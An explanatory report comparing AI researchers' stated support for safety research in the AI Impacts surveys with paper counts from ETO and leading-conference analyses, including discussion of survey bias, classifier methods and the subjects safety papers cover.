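# How much AI research is about safety, and why more researchers endorse it than do it

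## What is being compared

AI safety research is research whose main aim is to prevent harm from AI systems rather than make them more capable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 70% of the AI researchers it surveyed in autumn 2023 said society should prioritize safety research more than it did at the time. But safety research made up only about 2% of the AI literature from 2018 to 2023, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

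More recent counts at leading conferences give higher figures. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that safety made up 6.4% of the papers at ten conferences in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong forum analysis of three machine learning conferences, gives 6.1% for 2025 and 8.3% for 2026, based on the two that had already taken place. Whether any of these figures conflicts with the survey depends on what counts as safety research and on what a survey and a paper count can each measure.

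### What counts as safety research

For this purpose, the opposite of safety research is capabilities research, whose main aim is to make AI systems do more, or do it better. Many papers clearly belong to one category. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, is clearly a safety paper. It is about testing advanced models for abilities that could do serious harm, and Silva and Oduro cite it when they describe what the field now means by safety. RoboMME, which appears in *ICML 2026* (2026), Stanford AI Lab's list of its work at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, is clearly a capabilities paper. It presents a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or methods) for memory in general-purpose robots.

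A paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify. In this method, people rate a language model's answers, and developers then train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Safety researchers took it up as a means of alignment, which is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. But a model that does what its users ask is also a better product. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, gives a rough count of 25 preprints on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the method changing from a safety topic into standard practice. The total for safety research therefore depends heavily on whether these preprints are included.

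Grace and colleagues dealt with this difficulty by defining safety research according to its primary aim and excluding risk reduction that is a side effect of making systems more capable. This definition works for respondents thinking about research in general, but it is harder to apply to a particular abstract, because its authors may not state their aim or may have two.

Definitions of safety research also differ in scope. A broad definition includes work on the robustness, explainability, bias or reliable operation of any AI system, while a narrow one includes only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. The 2% figure uses a broad definition, which ETO's *How we define AI safety* sets out in full. Both conference counts use narrow definitions, so a looser definition cannot explain why their figures are higher.

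In practice, the narrow category is mostly interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, which together account for about 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In red-teaming, researchers test a system by trying to make it misbehave.

### Opinion, output, effort and reasons

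Stated support is what researchers say, in surveys or public statements, about the priority safety research should have. A survey can show how widespread that support is among the people who reply, though only 15% of those Grace and colleagues contacted did. It is a poor guide to how strong the support is, because respondents can say that society should do more of something without committing to anything, and in this survey they did not have to say what should be reduced to make room for it.

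Paper counts measure output. They come from bibliometric studies, which count and classify publications. Because nobody can read tens of thousands of papers, researchers leave most of the sorting to a classifier, which is a program, often a language model, that assigns papers to categories from their titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro ran 69,290 papers through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The result here is the number of safety papers as a share of a stated total.

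That total matters as much as the definition. By 2024 the world was producing about 258,000 AI publications a year, according to iAfrica's *Sub-Saharan Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global AI Research*, which draws on Stanford University's AI Index. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count accepted about 14,500 papers that year, or about 6% of that output. A share of conference papers describes a small and highly selective part of the literature, while a share of the whole also counts many journal articles from elsewhere.

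Such a count also gives every paper the same weight, whether it took two people a month or twenty people a year. It leaves out some work, too. Semafor, which first reported the 2% figure, noted that not all safety research becomes a public paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts among the omissions and describes them as a large part of safety work. A low share could therefore mean that few people tried to do safety research, that many tried and reviewers rejected their papers, or that many did the work and put it elsewhere.

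What AI companies publish is also research output, but each company decides which of its research the public sees and in what form. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares 59 blog posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic with 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It treats posts and papers as the same unit, which it names as its biggest fault. If the safety share of a company's posts falls, its safety teams may have shrunk, or its product teams may have started to write more.

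Headcounts and funding measure effort. Analysts usually state headcounts in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, another LessWrong post, estimates that about 1,100 people work on AI safety worldwide, roughly 500 of them in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The post describes each organisation's count as an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. This method can easily miss people who work on safety only some of the time.

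Companies raise the same objection to outside estimates of their staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, which the business intelligence firm Glass.ai compiled from public profiles and other online sources. Anthropic replied that safety runs through all its key teams and that the estimate was materially too low, but none of the four companies gave its own number. The objection is reasonable, but it is impossible to check without the companies' figures.

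None of this shows why anyone chose one subject over another. Finding out requires asking people, usually in interviews. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), for example, examined what helps or hinders research with human participants in AI safety and ethics. It surveyed 93 experts to find trends across disciplines and interviewed 17 for detailed individual accounts.

A study of seventeen people can reveal a reason that no questionnaire listed, but not how common it is. The survey was open to anyone who described their own research as relevant to AI safety and ethics, which is sensible for a study of obstacles inside the field. Finding out why most AI researchers do not work on safety at all would require interviewing those who stayed out of it, and even then, people may leave out the less flattering parts when they explain their own careers.

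### Three meanings of "gap"

People who say there is a gap between support for safety research and the amount of it may mean the field as a whole, the individual researcher, or an ideal that the field falls short of. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The collective gap is between what people want for the field and what the field does. Surveys provide evidence about the first, and paper counts, headcounts and funding provide evidence about the second. But we can't subtract 2% of papers from 70% of respondents, because the two percentages measure different things. Suppose every respondent wanted the share of safety papers to rise from 2% to 3%. The survey would show unanimous support for more safety research, even though a very small change would satisfy everybody. Survey answers show the direction and rough strength of the change respondents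 want ("more" or "much more") but not a target, and each answer is relative to what the respondent believed the current level to be.

Differences in dates and populations further complicate the comparison. Grace and colleagues asked their question in autumn 2023, and both conference counts put safety at 1.5% of papers for that year. The respondents asked for more safety research, and by 2025 its share at those conferences had roughly quadrupled, to about 6%. We cannot tell from the 2023 answers whether the same people would still ask for more.

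The conference counts are also a fairer comparison for the survey than the 2% figure. The survey's respondents had all published in one of six leading venues, four of which are among the ten that Silva and Oduro examined. The 2% figure covers far more authors, most of whom had no chance to take the survey.

The personal gap is between what a researcher endorses and what that researcher works on. It need not involve any inconsistency. A surgeon can believe that a country should spend more on vaccination and still keep operating. Respondents were asked what *society* should prioritize, not what they planned to work on themselves. The gap also fits other answers in the same survey, in which a majority called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in AI but did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

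With 70% of researchers in favour of safety research and 6% of papers about it, most supporters very likely work on something else. The totals don't show which researchers these are or why they work on other topics. Finding out requires data on both the views and the work of each person, either by linking survey answers to publication records or by asking people directly whether they would do safety research themselves. Interviews can then help explain the reasons, which might include a person's skills, the available funding, or a sincere belief that somebody else would do the work better.

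Another gap is between the present share of safety research and an ideal share. Its size depends partly on values, so no count can establish it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* states at the outset its author's view that the safety share of companies' research should be very high, then measures only what the share is. Similar facts can lead to the opposite conclusion. Semafor described the argument of people who think the risks of AI are exaggerated, that 30,000 safety papers in five years sounds like a lot for such a young technology.

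Comparisons with other fields do not settle the matter, because the answer depends heavily on which field one picks. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, one reader compared the 1,100 people in AI safety with nearly 691,000 full-time equivalents in British green jobs. Another participant replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of universal gravitation took one, and thought that a few thousand talented and focused people could make progress on a major technical problem. The first reader did not rule that out, but thought that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That last point seems to rest on a judgement about how bad the harm could be rather than on any headcount.

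The ideal share also depends on how safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI on their merits, without arbitrary lines between them. On that view, work on bias, misinformation and privacy helps to close the gap. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might look instead at the 28 papers, out of 2,182 on safety, that Silva and Oduro assigned to dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, deception by models and the control of untrustworthy ones. For that person, the overall share could double without narrowing the gap. A share also may not be the right unit. If making AI safe takes a particular number of people, that number does not fall because capabilities research has stopped growing, and a small field could still have too few people working on safety even as their percentage rises.

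## What researchers say they want

The figure of about 70% comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Apart from some additions, the questions have barely changed, which makes answers from different years comparable.

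### The question and who answered it

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published the previous year in at least one of six leading venues: the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool probably doesn't explain changes between the two years.

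The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on common criticisms of the surveys, Grace explains that this vague wording makes it harder for people to opt in or out based on their views about danger. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each, but only 15% of those it contacted took part.

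On the priority question, respondents said how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it already did, choosing from five answers ranging from "much less" to "much more". The questionnaire's definition of safety research covered only work whose primary aim is to reduce risk. For example, if a language model gives fewer dangerous medical answers only because it has learned more medicine, that improvement doesn't count as safety research.

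About 70% of respondents chose "more" or "much more", which leaves about 30% who thought the existing priority was right or too high.

That result may rest on far fewer than 2,778 answers, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by sending most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. If 5% of them got this question, there were about 140 answers, and the margin of error on a result of 70% is nearly 8 percentage points. If half of them got it, there were about 1,400 answers, and the margin is 2 to 3 points. Either way, a clear majority of the people who replied to the survey wanted more.

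AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, reports that 72% answered "more" or "much more". AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, or about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

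The 72% comes from press coverage rather than the survey's paper, so the 70% from 2023 is safer to quote. The two-point difference is too small to show that support grew, because chance could easily produce it even if every respondent in both years had answered the question.

The 2024 answers were about 21 months old when they appeared, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026. They also come mostly from researchers outside the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few researchers from these companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. The survey is therefore better evidence about researchers who publish than about the people who build the most capable systems.

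### What other surveys have found

Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question in 2019. Of the 524 researchers in their survey, 68% said AI safety should have a higher priority than it had at the time. They report 47% for the first AI Impacts survey in 2016, so most of the rise in support came before 2020.

Zhang and colleagues defined safety more loosely than AI Impacts did, as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy, and better at doing what their operators intend. Under this definition, a company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions better would be doing safety work, even if its only aim was to sell more subscriptions.

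Two such different definitions produced almost the same result, which is a little surprising. Perhaps respondents paid little attention to the definition and reacted to the word "safety". Or a change in opinion between 2019 and 2023 may have offset the effect of the stricter wording. We can't tell which from these two surveys.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how familiar they were with AI safety, on a scale from never having heard of it to having worked on it. On average, they were moderately familiar with it, so some who asked for more safety research probably had only a vague idea of how much already existed.

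More recent polls have mostly asked about other things. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll was open to people who had contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, a much looser requirement than publication at a leading conference. Nearly four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) appears to describe the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

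Wanting more safety research is different from wanting AI development to slow down. The fourth AI Impacts survey asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If 72% wanted more safety research and 63% preferred the current pace or a faster one, at least 35% must have held both views. So about half of the people who wanted more safety research, and possibly many more, did not prefer slower progress.

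### Objections to the surveys

The most serious doubt is about the 85% of researchers contacted by AI Impacts in 2023 who did not reply, because they may care less about safety than those who did. Among those who replied, 70% wanted more safety research. For support among everyone contacted to fall below half, no more than about 46% of those who did not reply could want the same. A difference that large is possible, but it would require a strong link between researchers' views on safety and their decision to take part.

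AI Impacts argues that the link is weak. Most people didn't know that the survey would ask about risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and human extinction did not come up until the third. If questions about risk put off large numbers of people, more of them would probably have quit partway through.

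Grace accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to reply. A handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, support among the remaining respondents would still be about 67%.

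Other people may have refused because they disliked the survey or the views they associated with it. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that this could explain about 10% of non-responses, although she thinks that unlikely. If all of these people opposed more safety research and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, overall support would be about 64%.

Another of AI Impacts' checks is less helpful here. Respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole group. This is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure. But a median can stay the same even if the share of people who answer "more" to a different question changes a lot.

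Participation also varied by demographic group, with women taking part at about two-thirds of the average rate and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia at 84% of it. Those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of catastrophic risk, so if anything their lower participation makes researchers look less worried than they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that expert surveys attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Neither point shows how the answers to the priority question would change with a more representative sample.

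The response rate is not unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys, in which those with more than 20,000 invitations had an expected response rate of around 10%. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 50% more respondents but a 4% response rate. This is a fair defence of how AI Impacts ran its survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

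Another objection is that answers depend on how the survey frames its questions. In 2023, some respondents estimated the probability that AI would outperform humans at every task by a given year, while others estimated the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. AI Impacts replies that it deliberately tests for such effects by giving random groups different versions of a question, and that it reports any it finds.

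Framing probably affects answers to the priority question less than it affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues suggest that framing has more influence on complex questions, and choosing between "less" and "more" is much easier than estimating a date decades away. Zhang and colleagues worded their question differently and got a similar result, which also suggests that small changes of wording matter little.

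The surrounding questions could still affect the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, notes that the questionnaire included an excerpt from computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Reading it might have made respondents more likely to ask for more safety research, although fewer than half did in that survey.

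A bigger change in format might also affect answers more than a change of wording. Portfolio mentions a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, which asked for a probability, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Both results can be true because someone can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern. But if a survey asked researchers to write down what their field needed more of, far fewer than 70% might think of safety.

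Some critics also suspect that AI Impacts shapes its surveys to please funders. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to court them. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing a bias and then reintroduce it for a funder's benefit. Although outsiders can't verify anyone's motives, AI Impacts has published the full set of questions for the 2023 survey and open-source code for a reanalysis of the results, so others can check the work.

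### More of what, and how much more?

Even if the 70% is accurate, we don't know what kind of safety research respondents had in mind. The questionnaire's definition covered more than one type of risk, so a researcher worried about deepfakes and another worried about extinction could both answer "more".

Answers to other questions suggest that many respondents were thinking of more than alignment. In the fourth survey, 83% said that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so about powerful AI systems with badly set goals. If respondents wanted more research on all of these problems, counts that use a narrow definition of safety leave out some of the work they wanted.

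The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 *Expert Survey* asked 53 experts to rate research areas, from a list of 105, on importance and tractability (how likely the work is to make progress). The institute multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents based on language models, for example, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, or 19.7 overall.

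The experts preferred practical testing to theory. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do ranked first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. But each expert rated only part of the list, and some scores appear to rest on just four people's ratings, so small differences in rank mean very little. The survey was about which safety research to do first, not how much there should be.

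The AI Impacts question doesn't show how much more researchers want either, since it named no amount and required no trade-off. It also didn't define what it means for society to prioritize something, so one person might think of government grants, another of conference papers, and another of the computing power that companies give their safety teams. And "more" could mean a larger share of AI research or a larger quantity. If the whole field doubles in size and safety research doubles with it, safety's share stays the same.

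Even when a large majority of researchers say they want more safety research, we may learn little about how much they want. Suppose 100 researchers would each like a different share of AI research to be about safety, with their preferences ranging from 1% to 30%. They answer "more" if the present share is below the one they prefer, and "less" if it is above.

| Preferred share | Number of researchers | Answer if the present share is 2% | Answer if the present share is 8% |
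|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Less | Less |
| 2% | 20 | About the same | Less |
| 3% | 30 | More | Less |
| 5% | 20 | More | Less |
| 10% | 10 | More | More |
| 15% | 6 | More | More |
| 30% | 4 | More | More |

The median researcher in this group wants safety to have 3% of research, and four want it to have more than 15%. When safety has 2%, 70 of the 100 say "more". When it has 8%, 20 say "more" and 80 say "less", although the share each researcher wants hasn't changed.

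Suppose instead that the 70 researchers who said "more" at 2% all prefer a share of 20%. All 70 would still say "more" at 8%. The 2023 result fits both groups equally well, even though one would be content with a very small increase and the other wants ten times as much safety research.

The answer "much more" doesn't solve this problem. A researcher who wants safety to grow from 2% to 6% of AI research could reasonably choose it, because that would triple its share, even though 94% of research would still be about other topics.

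Repeating the question as the share rises could help distinguish the two groups, since support would fall in the first and hold steady in the second. But this works only if respondents know roughly what the current share is, and the question doesn't tell them. Someone who last checked when the share was 2% may keep answering "more" long after it has passed the level they prefer. A better survey would ask people to divide a fixed budget between safety and everything else, and to estimate the current split.

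In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This would leave at most two-thirds of those budgets for other work.

None of the researchers in the table would go that far, even though 70 of them want more safety research when its share is 2%. The real respondents might be more ambitious, but answering "more" doesn't mean they want a third. We can't measure progress towards this target by counting papers, because the target is for spending. If safety papers cost the same on average as other papers, reaching a third would mean multiplying safety's share by about 17 if it is now 2%, or by about four if it is 8%.

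## How many AI papers are about safety

ETO's 2% and the 8% from leading conferences cover different years and very different collections of papers.

### The whole literature

ETO counts papers in its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles on every subject. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources, including arXiv, a preprint server, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications.

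Many papers appear in more than one of these sources, or come out first as a preprint and later in a journal. To avoid counting them twice, ETO merges two records if they share at least two of four details: title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). One shared detail is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The merged record keeps the earliest year, so if a preprint from December 2022 is published at a conference in July 2023, ETO counts it under 2022, while a conference count puts it under 2023.

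To find the AI papers, ETO trained models on the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers, which authors and editors had already tagged by subject. It then ran the models on the rest of the corpus from 2010 onwards. It has separate models for computer vision, natural language processing and robotics, and it counts any paper they pick out as AI. The resulting total is very broad and includes a lot of applied work in fields such as medicine.

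Nobody had tagged the safety papers, so ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not, using ETO's written definition. Other researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which runs ETO, independently marked 256 of the same articles using the same definition. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

To get more training examples, ETO used weak supervision, a method in which a program combines rough labels from many simple rules. ETO wrote 83 rules. Most checked for particular words, publication venues or years, and 14 relied on groups of articles with similar wording. For example, a rule might label any abstract that mentions adversarial examples as safety research. ETO kept only rules whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time. On average, about five rules applied to each article, and their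 labels conflicted on about a tenth of the articles.

ETO trained its classifier on the combined labels and tested it on staff-labelled articles set aside for that purpose. Of the test articles that the classifier identified as safety research, staff had labelled 73% the same way. The classifier found 80% of the articles that staff had labelled as safety research. ETO then ran it on every English-language AI article in the corpus.

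*The state of global AI safety research*, which gives ETO's first results, reports about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of AI research. Safety research grew by 315% over that period. The following year, ETO reported about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. Safety research had grown by 312%, with an especially big jump in 2023, but it was still about 2% of AI research.

Safety research can quadruple without changing this figure much, because AI research as a whole was also growing and each figure is a six-year average, with five years shared between the two periods. Rounding can also hide a change, since 1.6% and 2.4% both round to 2%.

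### A rough figure for 2019 to 2024

ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024. It doesn't give an overall share for safety, but its country tables allow a rough estimate. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It counts 459,932 AI articles of all kinds with an author in China, or 25% of all AI articles, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. Safety's share is therefore about 3%.

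ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles in total and a similar safety share, 2.8%. Both calculations use rounded percentages, so the estimate can't be more precise than "about 3%".

We can't conclude that safety's share rose from 2% to 3% in a year, because ETO's methods seem to have changed between editions. In the 2018 to 2023 edition, about 13,500 safety articles (30% of about 45,000) had American authors. The newer edition has only 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, when American authors should have published more. ETO improved its data on authors' organisations between the two editions, which probably explains most of the drop.

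Comparing figures within the newer edition gives better evidence of a trend. The table covers the nine countries for which ETO lists both safety articles and all AI articles, with shares calculated from ETO's counts.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
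| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 2.9% | 109% | 11% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 2.5% | 176% | 70% |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 130% | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries. Between 2019 and 2024, safety's share of AI articles rose by about a quarter in the United States and more than doubled in China. But China and India have the lowest shares in the table, and their AI output grew fastest. They produce about 35% of the world's AI articles between them. Because they account for a growing part of the total, they hold down the world average even while safety's share rises in each country.

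Safety makes up a larger share of AI articles at large technology companies than it does worldwide. In ETO's data, it accounts for about 9% of IBM's AI articles, 7% of Microsoft's and 5% of Tencent's.

ETO counts about 56,000 articles on AI safety, more than twice the roughly 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, but less than half of the more than 130,000 on large language models. The safety articles cover a wide range of subjects, not only how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Prominent clusters of safety research in ETO's first analysis included data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), gender bias, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning.

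The 3% figure also excludes articles without an English title or abstract, and ETO's coverage of Chinese publications is incomplete. Including the missing Chinese articles would probably lower the share, because only 1.5% of the Chinese articles ETO covers are about safety.

A yearly series would be more useful than a six-year average. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a free dataset, updated monthly, that marks which works in OpenAlex are about AI and which of those are about safety. Anyone could use it to calculate the share of AI works that are about safety each year, although errors in ETO's classifier would affect the result.

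### The leading conferences

Two counts of conference papers give yearly figures. One is a forum analysis of all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

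| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 data exclude NeurIPS because it takes place at the end of the year. The three conferences have had similar safety shares, so its absence probably makes little difference. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers in 2026, as it did in 2025, and only 6% of them are about safety, the share for the full year will still be about 7.6%.

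Safety's share of papers at these conferences rose from 2023 to 2025, but safety papers also fell further behind other papers in number. The number of safety papers rose by 643, while the number of other papers rose by almost 5,000. Safety accounted for about 11% of the additional papers, compared with 1.5% of all papers in 2023.

Silva and Oduro examined papers from four conferences on machine learning, three on natural language processing, and three on AI ethics. They sorted the papers in two stages, using two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In the first stage, the model assigned every paper to safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because the second stage could remove a paper that didn't belong but couldn't recover one already dropped. The first stage kept 3,172 papers as possible safety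 research.

In the second stage, the model reread each of these papers' titles and abstracts, with about 4,100 words of instructions that included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored each paper 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if safety was one of several equal goals, and 3 if safety was the primary goal. Silva and Oduro removed the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 and lowered safety's share over the six years from 4.6% to 3.1%.

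The yearly results are close to those from the three conferences. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The other 126 appeared in 2021 and 2022, about 0.7% of all papers in those two years. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of the total every year, and safety papers first outnumbered them in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213.

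Including the three ethics conferences hardly affects safety's share of papers. They published 2.5% of all the papers and 63 of the 2,182 on safety. Without them, the share in 2025 is still 6.4%.

### How far to trust the conference counts

To test their method, Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers to Gemma 4, a model from a different family, with the same instructions. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time. Most papers are obviously not about safety, so two models could agree often without being good at recognizing safety research. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.89, which is very high.

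The models agreed less about how central safety or ethics was to a paper. They agreed on whether to keep or remove 85% of the papers, but kappa was only 0.46. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most papers get the same label, and a measure designed to avoid this problem gave 0.79. Still, Silva and Oduro describe centrality as their weakest label, and it determines how many papers are in the final count.

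One of the two researchers also checked all 131 labels on which the models disagreed, including labels for race and social harm. She sided with the study's model on 96 of them (73%). She sided with it in only 12 of the 30 disagreements over whether a paper should pass the first stage, and in the other 18 the study's model had kept a paper she would have dropped. She sided with it in 29 of the 34 disagreements over whether safety or ethics was central enough. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain in the results.

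The two conference counts match closely, but the match is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 40,885 of the 69,290 papers in Silva and Oduro's count, or 59%, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 both counts contain exactly the same number of papers from these three conferences. Both also use closely related DeepSeek models to sort papers into four classes with nearly the same names. If these models tend to misclassify ordinary robustness papers as safety research, both counts will be too high.

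With Gemma 4's labels, the first stage would have kept 12.5% of the papers as safety or ethics, compared with 12.1% with DeepSeek's, which makes a mistake peculiar to DeepSeek less likely. But both models were given the same instructions, so the test can't show whether other researchers would have defined safety the same way. A stronger check would be for a separate team to write its own instructions and have several people read a random sample of the papers.

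The rise is more certain than the exact share in any year. An error that affected every year equally would make all the figures too high or too low, but it could not make a flat share appear to rise thirteenfold. The classifier's mistakes may have become more common, since papers about language models have multiplied and it might confuse some of them with safety research, but they would have to become far more common to produce the whole increase.

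The conference figures also look much closer to ETO's when they cover the same years. From 2019 to 2024, the three machine learning conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were about safety. This share is lower than the estimate of about 3% for the whole literature. Much of the contrast between "2%" and "8%" therefore comes from comparing an average over earlier years with a single recent year.

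### What the safety papers study

Both conference counts also sort safety papers by subject. The table gives the number in each subject and its share of all safety papers. Some of the less familiar subjects are:

- **Adversarial robustness:** making a model resist inputs that someone has designed to make it fail.
- **Safeguards:** measures such as filters that stop a model from giving harmful answers.
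- **Scalable oversight:** ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too extensive to check directly.
- **Agent foundations:** mathematical theory about how systems with goals reason and behave.

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
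| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such category | 91 (4%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (1%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2%) | 18 (1%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (2%) | 19 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
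| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1%) | 21 (1%) |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such category | 13 (1%) |
| All other subjects | 27 (1%) | 13 (1%) |

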